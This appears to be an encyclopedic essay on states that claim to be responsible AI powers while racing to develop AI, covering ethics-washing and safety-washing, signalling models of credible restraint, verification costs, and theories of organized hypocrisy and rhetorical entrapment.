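# States that call themselves responsible AI powers while speeding up AI development

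## What it means for a state to call itself a responsible AI power

A responsible AI power, as governments use the idea, is a state that builds or buys advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and claims to manage its dangers well. Since 2019 the United States, China, the European Union and a number of smaller states have made this claim in declarations, charters, laws and new institutions. Most of them are also trying to get ahead of one another. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expressed both aims in a speech in New York on 10 November 2026. He said the United States and China had to show how two nations can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other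 directly of serious incidents, but he did not commit to slowing development.

In May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In June, he named a Chinese lead as the main danger (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). These positions don't obviously contradict each other, since a government that doubts that its rival will be careful can want both the lead and the talks for that reason. But the November speech left unclear what the United States would now refrain from doing.

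### Brand, racing and constraint

A state's responsible-AI brand is its public claim, made through words, institutions or rankings, that it develops and uses AI responsibly. Examples include a summit declaration, a new safety institute, or a high AI governance ranking that a minister cites in speeches.

A state can use responsible AI as a brand for commercial advantage and also intend to live up to it. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, told the magazine Forschung & Lehre in 2021 that Europe had already lost parts of the technology competition to the United States and China, though nobody wanted to admit it. The European idea, as he described it, was that if people could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, trustworthy technology might be the selling point that put Europe back in front. He thought the basic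 idea was exactly right.

Racing means developing or deploying AI faster than a state otherwise would because a rival might get there first. Large budgets alone don't show that a state is racing, since it might spend as much to improve its hospitals. A constraint is a rule or cost that stops a state from doing something with AI that it would otherwise have done. Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes directly, and this is much of why it is hard to judge a state's claim to be a responsible AI power.

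A state can also race and constrain itself at the same time. A government might forbid its police to scan faces in the street while it subsidises data centres to overtake a competitor. The ban is a real constraint if the police wanted to scan faces, but it doesn't slow the race for computing power. So it helps to ask which conduct a state's claim to be responsible covers, and whether the state is racing in that area or another.

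### Ethics-washing and safety-washing

The terms for questioning such claims were first used about companies. Ethics-washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. In a much-cited case, Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after protests about its membership. The members were unpaid, were expected to meet four times a year, and had no power to bind Google's developers.

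Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, had already described the pattern, taking his term for it from a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. His corporate example was Google DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner recalled a conference at which a member of the company's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the data scandal. In his account, talk of ethics was taking the place of industry self-regulation, and it offered a way to ignore the law as easily as a way to go beyond it.

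Wagner's other example was the European Commission, which had announced that it would base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply enforce the Charter. He argued that rights restated as ethical guidance become "potential fundamental rights", which no one can enforce in court and which the Commission would turn into law only after enough people had violated them in public.

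Metzinger, a member of the group that wrote those guidelines, criticized them when they came out in April 2019. He wrote that the text was a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on its subject. He described the ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", in extracts that survive in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some of the drafting, shared his disappointment and quoted his accusation that industry cultivates ethical debates to "buy time".

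Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies had used the word "ethics" to promote deregulation and hands-off governance. She called the opposite mistake "ethics bashing", which means treating moral philosophy as nothing more than ethics boards and self-governance schemes, so that people who scorn the boards come to scorn moral argument too.

Safety-washing is greenwashing with claims about AI safety instead of the environment. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term by analogy. Its opening example is a two-acre butterfly preserve that Chevron spent little on and then spent many millions advertising. Its AI example is a new company that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence. The post acknowledges that greenwashing often does some environmental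 good and that some of the people involved care. A commenter remembered hearing "safety-washing" among AI ethicists as early as 2018, so the post probably popularized the term rather than inventing it.

Meanwhile, the language of at least one company had moved in the direction the newer term implies. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website from 2015 to mid-2025. Only 16 contained any form of the word "ethics", while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. These counts don't show whether OpenAI's conduct was better or worse than its language.

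The charge of safety-washing reached governments at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, accused world leaders of lending their legitimacy to an agenda that suited the large AI companies. Its complaint is almost the opposite of the one on LessWrong, which is about people who pretend to work on making very powerful AI safe. AlgoSoc argued that concern about such AI is itself a distraction from harms that AI systems already cause. Two critics can therefore accuse the same summit of safety-washing and disagree about what real safety work would be, so the accusation means little unless the critic specifies which danger the state is neglecting.

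### When the speaker is a state

The charge against companies is that they fear regulation, so they display good conduct to persuade the government that regulation is unnecessary. This explanation only partly applies to a state, because a state writes the rules. It does not need to head off a legislature that it controls, and it can usually turn its promises into law. Outsiders can therefore infer more when a state leaves its principles voluntary for years than when a company does. The state may have good reasons, such as uncertainty about what to require, but it cannot claim that it lacks the power to make the principles binding.

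A state that writes its own rules for responsible AI also decides which uses they cover. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A government can therefore follow all of its own rules while racing to develop AI for the uses it exempted.

A state also has no outside regulator. A British authority could examine DeepMind's use of patient records, but no international body can inspect a great power's AI programme and fine it. Domestic courts and parliaments may hold a government to account in a similar way if they are independent enough. Outside pressure comes only from other states, most of which have their own interests in whether the state is judged responsible.

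A state also has more audiences than a company. A company speaks to customers, investors and regulators, while a state has to address voters, soldiers, allies, rivals and its own AI firms, often in the same week. Bessent's tone in New York was diplomatic. A few weeks earlier, he had told a committee of the US Congress that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He also defended keeping advanced chips from other countries and spoke of holding innovation at "the optimal growth rate". Political scientists call such a gap between words and actions organized hypocrisy when it lasts because the words satisfy one audience and the actions another.

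Secrecy makes the largest practical difference. Outsiders can buy a commercial chatbot and test it. They can't do this with software that proposes targets to a commander, and the state that owns the software decides what they hear about it. Wagner listed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- early and regular participation by outsiders
- independent external oversight
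- transparent procedures for decisions
- a stable and justified list of standards
- no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of how the commitment relates to existing law, above all where the two conflict

Wagner had technology design in mind, but most of the list also applies reasonably well to states. The conditions on participation, oversight and transparency are hardest to meet for military AI, because a government can invoke national security against all three. Wagner asked for oversight that was independent but "not necessarily public", which would allow for an inspector with security clearance or a parliamentary committee that meets in private.

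### Three different failings

Critics who accuse a state of washing may mean that it is insincere, that it is inconsistent, or that it made a sincere promise but gave it up under competitive pressure. Each accusation requires different evidence and has a different remedy.

A state is insincere if it never meant what it said. Metzinger accuses industry of this in his remark about buying time. Insincerity is hard to prove without internal documents, and harder still in a government, where the foreign ministry may believe in a declaration that the defence ministry has no plan to follow.

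A state is inconsistent when its words don't match its conduct or its other words, whatever its motives. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump urged care with AI and then, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, rejected any global regulation and anything else that might restrain the technology. During the same visit, according to Bessent, he agreed with Xi Jinping on a limit to its military use. The two statements could be reconciled if Trump objects to international regulators but not to understandings between leaders. The tension is still plain, but one can infer little from it about whether he meant either statement.

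A practice can also do what it promises while serving another purpose. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that privacy and safety techniques that companies present as protective may really protect people and still help the companies steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards. Accusing the companies of bluffing would therefore miss the point. Similarly, a national safety institute could run excellent tests while ministers cite its existence as a reason not to legislate.

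The least familiar case is a promise that competition overtakes. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, defines ethics suppression as ethical oversight that exists formally but has little effect on decisions. It differs from ethics-washing in that reviewers lose influence inside the organisation. Competition shortens the time for review, reviewers can still advise but can no longer stop a release, and responsibility is split across legal, engineering and policy teams until nobody can settle a dispute. This can happen without anyone renouncing ethics. Frimpong compared public documents and press reports on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and found that all four had visible ethics structures with less authority than their visibility suggested.

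The study describes this process better than it proves it. Frimpong coded the data alone and had no interviews or internal records. He also chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over ethics, so his sample was unlikely to include cases where competition left oversight intact. He does not discuss states. Applying his findings to them is an inference, though a natural one, because a defence ministry that believes its rival is months ahead has the same reasons to shorten a review as a company about to launch a product.

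If a state never meant to keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, its oversight body will never have stopped anything. If the state meant the promise but abandoned it under competition, there should be an earlier period in which reviewers delayed or refused projects, followed by one in which they no longer could. Public exposure may shame an insincere government, but it will have less effect on a sincere one that fears falling behind. That government would need some assurance about its rival.

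### Whether the charge can fail

Defenders of any of these governments can fairly complain that critics fault a state whatever it does. Critics call it racing if the state passes no rules, cover if it publishes principles, and an attempt to export its standards if it enacts a strict law. No act of governance could then count in the state's favour, and the charge of washing would be unfalsifiable. Frimpong's treatment of Microsoft comes close to this reasoning. He found less visible evidence of conflict there than at Google or OpenAI, but took the case to show that even mature oversight weakens under pressure.

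A state's claim to be a responsible AI power should be judged by what it forbids. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that the 2019 EU guidelines were originally going to contain "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out. Industry representatives on the expert group pressed for the expression to be removed, and the final version dropped both it and the word "non-negotiable". Instead, the guidelines described "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. It is much harder to establish that a government has weighed a tension badly than that it has crossed a red line. Wagner had feared that guidelines would substitute for law, but the EU went on to pass the AI Act of 2024, which counts in its favour by the same standard because it prohibits some uses outright.

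The military understanding of November 2026 shows how much can depend on wording. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Bessent's version, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would prohibit some uses of AI once "major" was defined. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", a standard that almost any system with an off switch could meet.

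Even when a state prohibits a weapon, it gives up nothing if it never wanted that weapon. The definition of constraint therefore depends on what the state would otherwise have done. This comparison leads to the theory of signals and what states give up to send them. It also allows a government to show that it is constrained, which an accusation of washing alone does not.

### The main claims, 2019–2026

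- April 2019: The European Commission's expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI.
- May 2019: The members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI.
- November 2021: UNESCO's member states, China among them, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- February 2023: The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.
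- October 2023: China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2023: The United States, China, the EU and others signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.
- Mid-2024: The United Arab Emirates issued a charter for the development and use of AI.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force.
- July 2025: China published a global action plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.
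- September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents, the subject of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- November 2026: Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in military AI decisions, on Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

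## What makes a promise of restraint believable

A state's signature on a promise to use AI responsibly is evidence of its intentions only if states that intend to keep the promise are more likely to sign than states that don't. Economists and political scientists study such problems with signalling models, in which one party knows its own intentions and another has to infer them from the first party's actions.

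### A model of signing and cheating

Suppose that a state facing a particular promise is either restrained, and would keep it, or racing, and would sign and then carry on as before. Outsiders can't tell which. Four quantities decide whether the state signs:

- *b* is what being believed is worth to the state, for example in trade or in less suspicion from rivals.
- *c* is what keeping the promise costs a restrained state.
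- *p* is the probability that someone catches a racing state cheating.
- *k* is what the racing state then pays, whether in sanctions, lost contracts or public shaming.

A restrained state that signs gains *b* and gives up *c*, so it signs if *c* is at most *b*. A racing state also gains *b* but expects to lose *p* × *k*, so it stays out if *p* × *k* is greater than *b*. The promise separates the two types only if both conditions hold:

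*c* ≤ *b* and *p* × *k* > *b*

Suppose a state gains *b* = 10 by signing a pledge of restraint, loses *c* = 3 by keeping it, and loses *k* = 20 if caught breaking it. A restrained state comes out 7 ahead, so it signs. If the chance of detection is 0.2, a state that plans to cheat expects to lose 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it comes out 6 ahead and also signs. If the chance is 0.6, it expects to lose 12, which is more than the 10 it would gain, so it doesn't sign. It breaks even when the chance is 0.5. If detection stayed at 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 50 to deter it from signing.

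A racing state could also sign and then comply because it feared the penalty. The model excludes this case by setting a racing state's loss from compliance above 10. If that loss were 8, the state would sign and comply at a detection rate of 0.6. The promise would then constrain the state, although its signature would reveal nothing about its intentions.

### What a signature tells an observer

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observer should change their mind. Imagine 100 states, of which 30 are restrained and 70 are racing. Before anyone signs, the observer thinks that any one of them has a 30% chance of being restrained. If all 100 sign, 30 of the 100 signatories are restrained and the observer has learned nothing. If half the racing states stay out, the signatories are 30 restrained states and 35 racing ones, and the probability rises to

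0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

Even if half the racing states refuse to sign a text, an observer will still think a signatory is slightly more likely to be racing than restrained. A signature proves that a state is restrained only if every racing state refuses to sign.

So far, the model has held the value of being believed fixed, but audiences who know that cheats sign will give less credit for signing. Suppose a signature is worth 10 multiplied by the probability that observers assign to restraint. If everyone signed, it would be worth only 3, less than the 4 that a cheat expects to lose when detection is 0.2. Racing states would therefore drop out until a signature was worth exactly 4. At that point, about 64% of racing states sign, and observers believe a signatory with 40% probability. Weak enforcement therefore makes a signature slightly meaningful, provided that the audience is sceptical.

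A signature without enforcement is cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. The US-led declaration on military AI comes close to cheap talk, since CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes it as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed regulatory framework. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act whose burden a sincere state can bear but an insincere one would find too great to copy.

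### Four kinds of cost

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could make its commitments more credible by deliberately restricting its own later choices. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) discusses the history of this idea. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send costly signals. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost. Or they can sink costs by spending money upfront that they won't get back. Fearon gives the example of mobilizing troops, but as Slantchev later argued, mobilization also ties leaders' hands, because it changes what the state will find it worthwhile to do next.

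Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in both when a state pays them and whether payment depends on its later actions. A state pays sunk costs now, whatever it does later, and tied-hands costs later, only if it breaks its word. Combining these properties differently gives two more kinds of cost. A state pays installment costs in the future whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. It pays reducible costs now but can recover them by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, recovers part of the expense if it goes to war, because fewer of its people die.

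*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its word? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
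| Reducible | Now | Yes, at least partly | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET also counts unilateral policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of tying a government's hands. They work only if somebody will punish the government for acting otherwise. If nobody will, *k* is close to zero and the statement is cheap talk. The brief is more persuasive about the risks governments take on unintentionally. When the United States promotes AI built on democratic values, it risks a rift with partners who don't share them and exposes itself to charges of hypocrisy.

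Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read about a country that had threatened war over territory and attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If the same holds for AI, a modest gesture of responsibility may persuade nobody. But the participants were members of the public judging an abstract threat, and audiences have different reasons to doubt a promise of restraint.

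### Why an expensive gesture can fail

Spending money can prove restraint only if the expense is more than a racing state would gain by signing and less than a restrained state would gain. In the earlier worked example with detection at 0.2, signing leaves a restrained state 7 ahead and a racing state 6 ahead. If signing also requires an upfront expense of 6.5 that neither gets back, the restrained state still gains 0.5 and signs, while the racing state would lose 0.5 and stays out. The margin is narrow, since only an expense between 6 and 7 separates the two.

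If the detection rate falls to 0.1, the racing state expects to lose 2 by cheating, which is less than the 3 that a restrained state loses by being honest. The racing state then gains 8 from signing and the restrained state gains 7, so any sunk cost high enough to deter the racing state would also deter the restrained one. A sunk cost can separate the two types only if the expected loss from cheating is greater than the loss from being honest.

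A costly signal of restraint is believable only if an aggressive government would not bear the same cost. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think this condition will fail where the stakes are highest. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Any American government would want to avoid a preventive attack while it was building such a system. But an aggressive government would gain more from avoiding an attack, because it could dominate its rivals afterwards. It would therefore accept any cost that a restrained government would accept, and wait until the system was built. Installment costs, which a government bears over time, have the same weakness.

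Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. They suggest that the United States could put assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its commitment. In the worked example, a deposit of more than 30 would raise the total penalty above 50 and deter cheating even at a detection rate of 0.2. They concede that escrow of this kind is nearly unprecedented, and that a state which expected lasting dominance might be willing to lose any deposit.

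### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Much of this theory grew out of the study of threats. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that promises of restraint are harder to make believable than threats, partly because the public may not enforce them. Voters may think a leader weak for retreating from a threat, but if they distrust a rival, they have little reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise to it. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Patell and Guest cite contrary evidence from a survey experiment by Takei. The evidence is mixed, but a government that tells voters it must win the AI race can't expect them to be angry when it speeds up development.

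An honest state also gives up more by showing restraint than by making a threat. A state that arms itself to show resolve still has the weapons afterwards, whereas one that gives up weapons to show restraint becomes more vulnerable to other states. If that vulnerability pushes *c* above *b*, a restrained state will refuse to sign, and its refusal will look like a racing state's. Yoder gives a related case from the late nineteenth century, when Britain had to judge whether a rising, protectionist United States wanted an open world economy. The United States might have wanted one but still preferred to let Britain bear the burden of providing it.

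Promises of restraint are harder to believe over longer periods. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while others can still block its rise, whatever it plans to do once they can't, so in the model *k* shrinks as the state grows stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They pair it with type shift, in which a state's intentions change because its leaders are replaced or change their minds. An observer may correctly conclude that today's government is restrained and still know little about the government that will control a much more capable system in five years.

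### Proxy compliance

Most claims to be a responsible AI power come with published principles, test reports and new offices as well as a signed commitment. These are easier to observe than whether the government's AI does less harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models what happens when visible signs of responsibility are easier to produce than responsible conduct.

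Burnat and Davidson model a company that sells an AI system, a customer that uses it and a regulator. The company chooses how open the system will be to audits and how much to do to reduce harm. The customer buys only if the system meets a minimum standard of openness, and then decides how closely to monitor it. The regulator can punish the company only with evidence. Openness beyond the minimum would cost the company money and make punishment more likely, so the company stops at the minimum. It reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the company meets the visible standard but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

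The customer's monitoring could make up for a weak regulator, but only if the customer can act on what it finds. A customer that has built its work around one system can't credibly threaten to leave, so it has less reason to look. The company then faces less evidence and does less to reduce harm.

In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing, and each 0.01 of mitigation lowers that chance by one percentage point:

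| Setting | Openness to audit | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is costly, no independent audit | 0.2 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 0.2 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audit | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0% |

Openness to audit, the visible sign of responsibility, is the same in every row. Someone who looked only at the company's compliance with the standard could not tell the system with a 37% chance of harm from the one with none. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration instead of estimating them from data, so the sizes of the effects mean little. The logic matters more, and it holds even if nobody at the company lies.

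The model applies to states only by analogy. In its basic form, mitigation is proportional to the penalty that the regulator can impose. A great power has no regulator, so in the model its penalty and its mitigation would both be zero, however thorough the audit. A real state has some incentive to mitigate because it suffers some of the harm that its own AI causes. A defence ministry, for example, has a strong reason to fix targeting software that endangers its own soldiers. It would probably take less trouble over harms to foreigners, unless its law or its soldiers' own standards required it.

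Yoder observes that allies can punish a state for breaking its word only if they can credibly threaten to leave, and an ally that depends on the state for its defence cannot. An audit alone may not make a promise believable either. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the organizations they audit can share an interest in appearing rigorous, in which case the audit adds little more than another visible sign of responsibility.

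### What it costs to be checked

Inspections make a broken promise easier to detect, but they can also expose honest states to spying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations of early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections offered reassurance, but also a chance to spy. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

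In the model, inspection raises both the chance of detection, *p*, and the cost of honesty, *c*. Suppose that raising detection from 0.2 to 0.6 requires a state to show inspectors secrets worth 8. The racing state no longer signs, but neither does the restrained state, because honesty would cost it 11 for a benefit of 10. False alarms can also prevent an agreement. With a penalty of 20, a restrained state whose other costs are 3 will sign only if the chance of a wrongful accusation is at most 35%.

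Daley applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of power, which helps inspectors. But the same data centre may serve both a commercial product and a military programme, and records of how its chips were used could reveal how fast the state can mobilize them. Better analysis of what the inspected state hands over catches more cheating but also exposes more secrets. Inspectors may also discover a forbidden run too late, after the developer has trained and copied the model.

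What counts as enough checking is partly a political decision. Daley points out that opponents of an agreement can treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement cannot be verified. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by accepting a detection rate too low to deter cheating.

### Where the model misleads

Nobody can look up the values of *b*, *c*, *p* and *k*. A government that wants credit for restraint has reason to exaggerate what it is giving up, and its critics have reason to say it gave up nothing. The model is useful for showing which facts matter, but an outsider will usually have to settle for rough evidence about each.

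A state may also have other reasons for an expensive act. CSET lists large testing facilities as a sunk cost, but they also help a government find out which weapons work. Similarly, Yoder argues that when defensive weapons are the cheapest way to fight, many hostile states will buy them too, so buying them proves little. And a state that wants to reassure its rivals will offer the most innocent explanation for whatever it does.

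The model can also make cheap talk look less useful than it is. If two states both fear that one of them will mistake an AI accident for an attack, they have good reason to tell each other the truth about the accident, even without the threat of a penalty. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could therefore be useful even if neither gave up anything to create it. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) draws on models in which cheap talk carries information, including one by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which talk about several issues is informative where talk about a single issue could not be. One reason, from Trager's own work, is that a state that admits it cares less about one dispute gives up its chance of concessions there, which makes its claim to care about the other more believable.

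Yoder doubts that this helps a state reassure others, because a state with hostile aims wants to hide which issue it cares about most. Patell and Guest still see some value in sustained diplomacy. If officials describe the same limited aims year after year, the repetition is weak evidence of what they want, and the two sides can use the talks to negotiate commitments that require more sacrifice.

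### Five questions for any responsible-AI claim

The model and its weaknesses suggest five questions to ask when a state says that it develops or uses AI responsibly.

1. **What does the claim forbid that the state wants to do?** A promise that is vague, or that forbids only what nobody wants, costs even a racing state nothing to keep, so every state will sign it.

2. **Who checks?** The checker needs access to the systems that the promise covers and enough independence to report a breach. It also has to find the breach in time for others to respond. A government that checks only itself may do so honestly, but outsiders have little reason to raise their estimate of *p*.

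3. **What does a breach cost?** Somebody has to be both able and willing to impose the penalty. Because the model multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection, a severe sanction for something that nobody can detect deters no one, and neither does perfect detection of something that nobody will punish.

4. **Does it survive a change of government?** A president's statement can lapse with the presidency, whereas a successor who wants to abandon a law usually has to repeal it in public. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. A later government could delete the words, so they add that institutions should make deletion difficult.

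5. **Would the state have acted so anyway?** This differs from asking what the state wants, because a state may want a system that it lacks the chips or engineers to build. A promise not to build it then forbids something desirable and still changes nothing. Better evidence is a project that the state had planned and paid for, and then stopped after making the promise, provided that the project was not already failing.

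## When states break such promises, and when they are held to them

In the signalling model, a state keeps a promise it would rather break only if the penalty for breaking it is too high. Most promises about AI have no court or inspector to enforce them, so the penalty has to come from people who object. Political scientists have two opposed accounts of what those people achieve. In one, organized hypocrisy, the state satisfies some audiences with words and others with actions, and the gap between them lasts. In the other, rhetorical entrapment, critics quote the state's words back to it until it acts on them.

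### Organized hypocrisy

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organization theorist, developed the idea in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) by contrasting a factory with a parliament. A factory survives by making things efficiently, so its managers' plans need to match what its workers do. A parliament survives by reflecting the demands of groups that disagree, and it can give one group a speech, another a resolution and another the money. Brunsson thought hypocrisy was harmful in a factory but normal in a parliament, and he saw real organizations as mixtures of the two.

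Lipson (2002) argues in *Peacekeeping* that an organization faces pressure to be effective and pressure to look legitimate, and that these require different conduct. The organization therefore keeps one set of offices and procedures for doing the work and another for outsiders to see. It keeps the two separate, which organization theorists call decoupling, so that the second doesn't interfere with the work.

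Lipson applied this theory to United Nations peacekeeping in the 1990s. The rules required peacekeepers to have the consent of the warring parties, to stay impartial and to use force only in self-defence. But a mission sometimes had to take sides against a party that threatened it, or use force to protect civilians. He found that the theory fitted, though he called his findings preliminary. He expected hypocrisy to be most likely where there is no accepted way to measure performance. Responsible AI development is such a case, because there is no record of the accidents that careful officials prevented.

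Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, brought the idea into international relations in 1999 with a book on sovereignty, a rule that states endorse and routinely violate. He wrote about rulers instead of states, and assumed that rulers mainly want to stay in power. They have to satisfy both foreign and domestic audiences, and no court has the authority to settle conflicts between the two. He therefore expected more hypocrisy between states than within them. Krasner thought that practical calculation could always override principle, writing that "clubs can always be trump", while Brunsson thought that the two coexist and neither wins.

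If these accounts are right, a gap between a state's words and its actions should last as long as the state needs both audiences and neither insists on comparing the two. Words may even replace action, since critics who think a new ethics office is dealing with a problem will press less hard for a law. But the theory is easy to apply too freely. Lipson reports Turan Kayaoglu's objection that Krasner explained rulers' choices by pressure from their constituents but never showed what the constituents wanted. An analyst who calls a state's AI policy organized hypocrisy should be able to name both audiences and show that each gets something it wants.

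### Rhetorical entrapment

In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union (EU) agreed to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe when most of its members had reasons not to. Of the twelve members in the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies, and France had reason to fear that influence would shift towards Germany. The applicants couldn't force the EU to admit them. The EU accounted for roughly 40–65% of most applicants' trade, while they accounted for no more than about 5% of its members' external trade. As their weak position would suggest, they at first got only association agreements, the earliest signed in December 1991, which protected Western farmers and steelmakers and did not promise membership.

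Western Europe had been making promises for decades. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community gave any European state the right to apply for membership, and the Community's leaders had often spoken of a continent united in freedom. They risked little by saying this during the Cold War, when no communist government was going to apply. After 1989 the new governments applied and quoted the old speeches. They also had allies inside the Community, including Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission. In August 1991 he said it was no good making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions on Monday.

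In Schimmelfennig's account, entrapment begins when a government publicly endorses a principle, whether sincerely or for advantage. Later its interests conflict with that principle, and critics point out the inconsistency. The government wants to remain a credible member of its community, so it stops objecting and agrees to a small step, which makes the next one harder to refuse. In June 1992 the European Commission wrote about the associated countries' membership almost as if everyone had already agreed to it. A year later, in Copenhagen, the members promised that these countries would join once they met certain conditions. Negotiations with the first five began in March 1998, and all ten had joined by 2007.

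The reluctant governments could reject the principle, attack the good faith of the people invoking it, or deny that it applied. Rejecting the idea of a democratic Europe would have undermined their own place in the Community. Václav Havel, the Czech president and former dissident, was hard to discredit. And although the applicants weren't ready in the early 1990s, that was no reason to deny them membership later. So the opponents stopped arguing against membership without changing their minds, and kept fighting over minor trade concessions.

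This silence also weakens the evidence. Schimmelfennig acknowledged that he could not show directly that these governments acted out of fear for their reputation. Some may have agreed because membership seemed distant and agreeing demanded little of them. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) reconsidered whether the theory still explains enlargement after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If a member now has both security reasons and principled reasons to admit a new country, it is harder to tell which were decisive.

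In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink describe a similar process between a repressive government and its own citizens. They call it the spiral model, and it has five phases:

1. The government represses its opponents, who get word to activists abroad.
2. It denies the charges and tells foreigners to mind their own business.
3. Under pressure, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners.
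4. It accepts the norm as valid by ratifying treaties and changing its laws.
5. It comes to follow the norm as a matter of routine.

Entrapment starts in the third phase. A concession the government meant only to quiet its foreign critics makes it easier for the domestic opposition to organize and gives it words to quote. The government can also respond with more repression, which stops the process.

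Both accounts can be true of the same promise at different times. For three decades the pledge of a united Europe fit the account of organized hypocrisy, because governments could please audiences with it without having to act on it. It began to constrain them once there were people who could claim what was promised.

### Evidence from human-rights treaties

Human-rights treaties are a good test of both accounts, because most governments have made the same promises and other governments have little reason to enforce them. According to *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, 83% of states violated the UN Convention against Torture in an average year between 1987 and 2004, and 42% did so systematically. Among democracies, the figures were 77% and 30%. Governments with very bad human-rights records also ratify treaties at about the same rate as governments with good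 ones. In *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer explain this by arguing that ratifying is an easy way to gain legitimacy.

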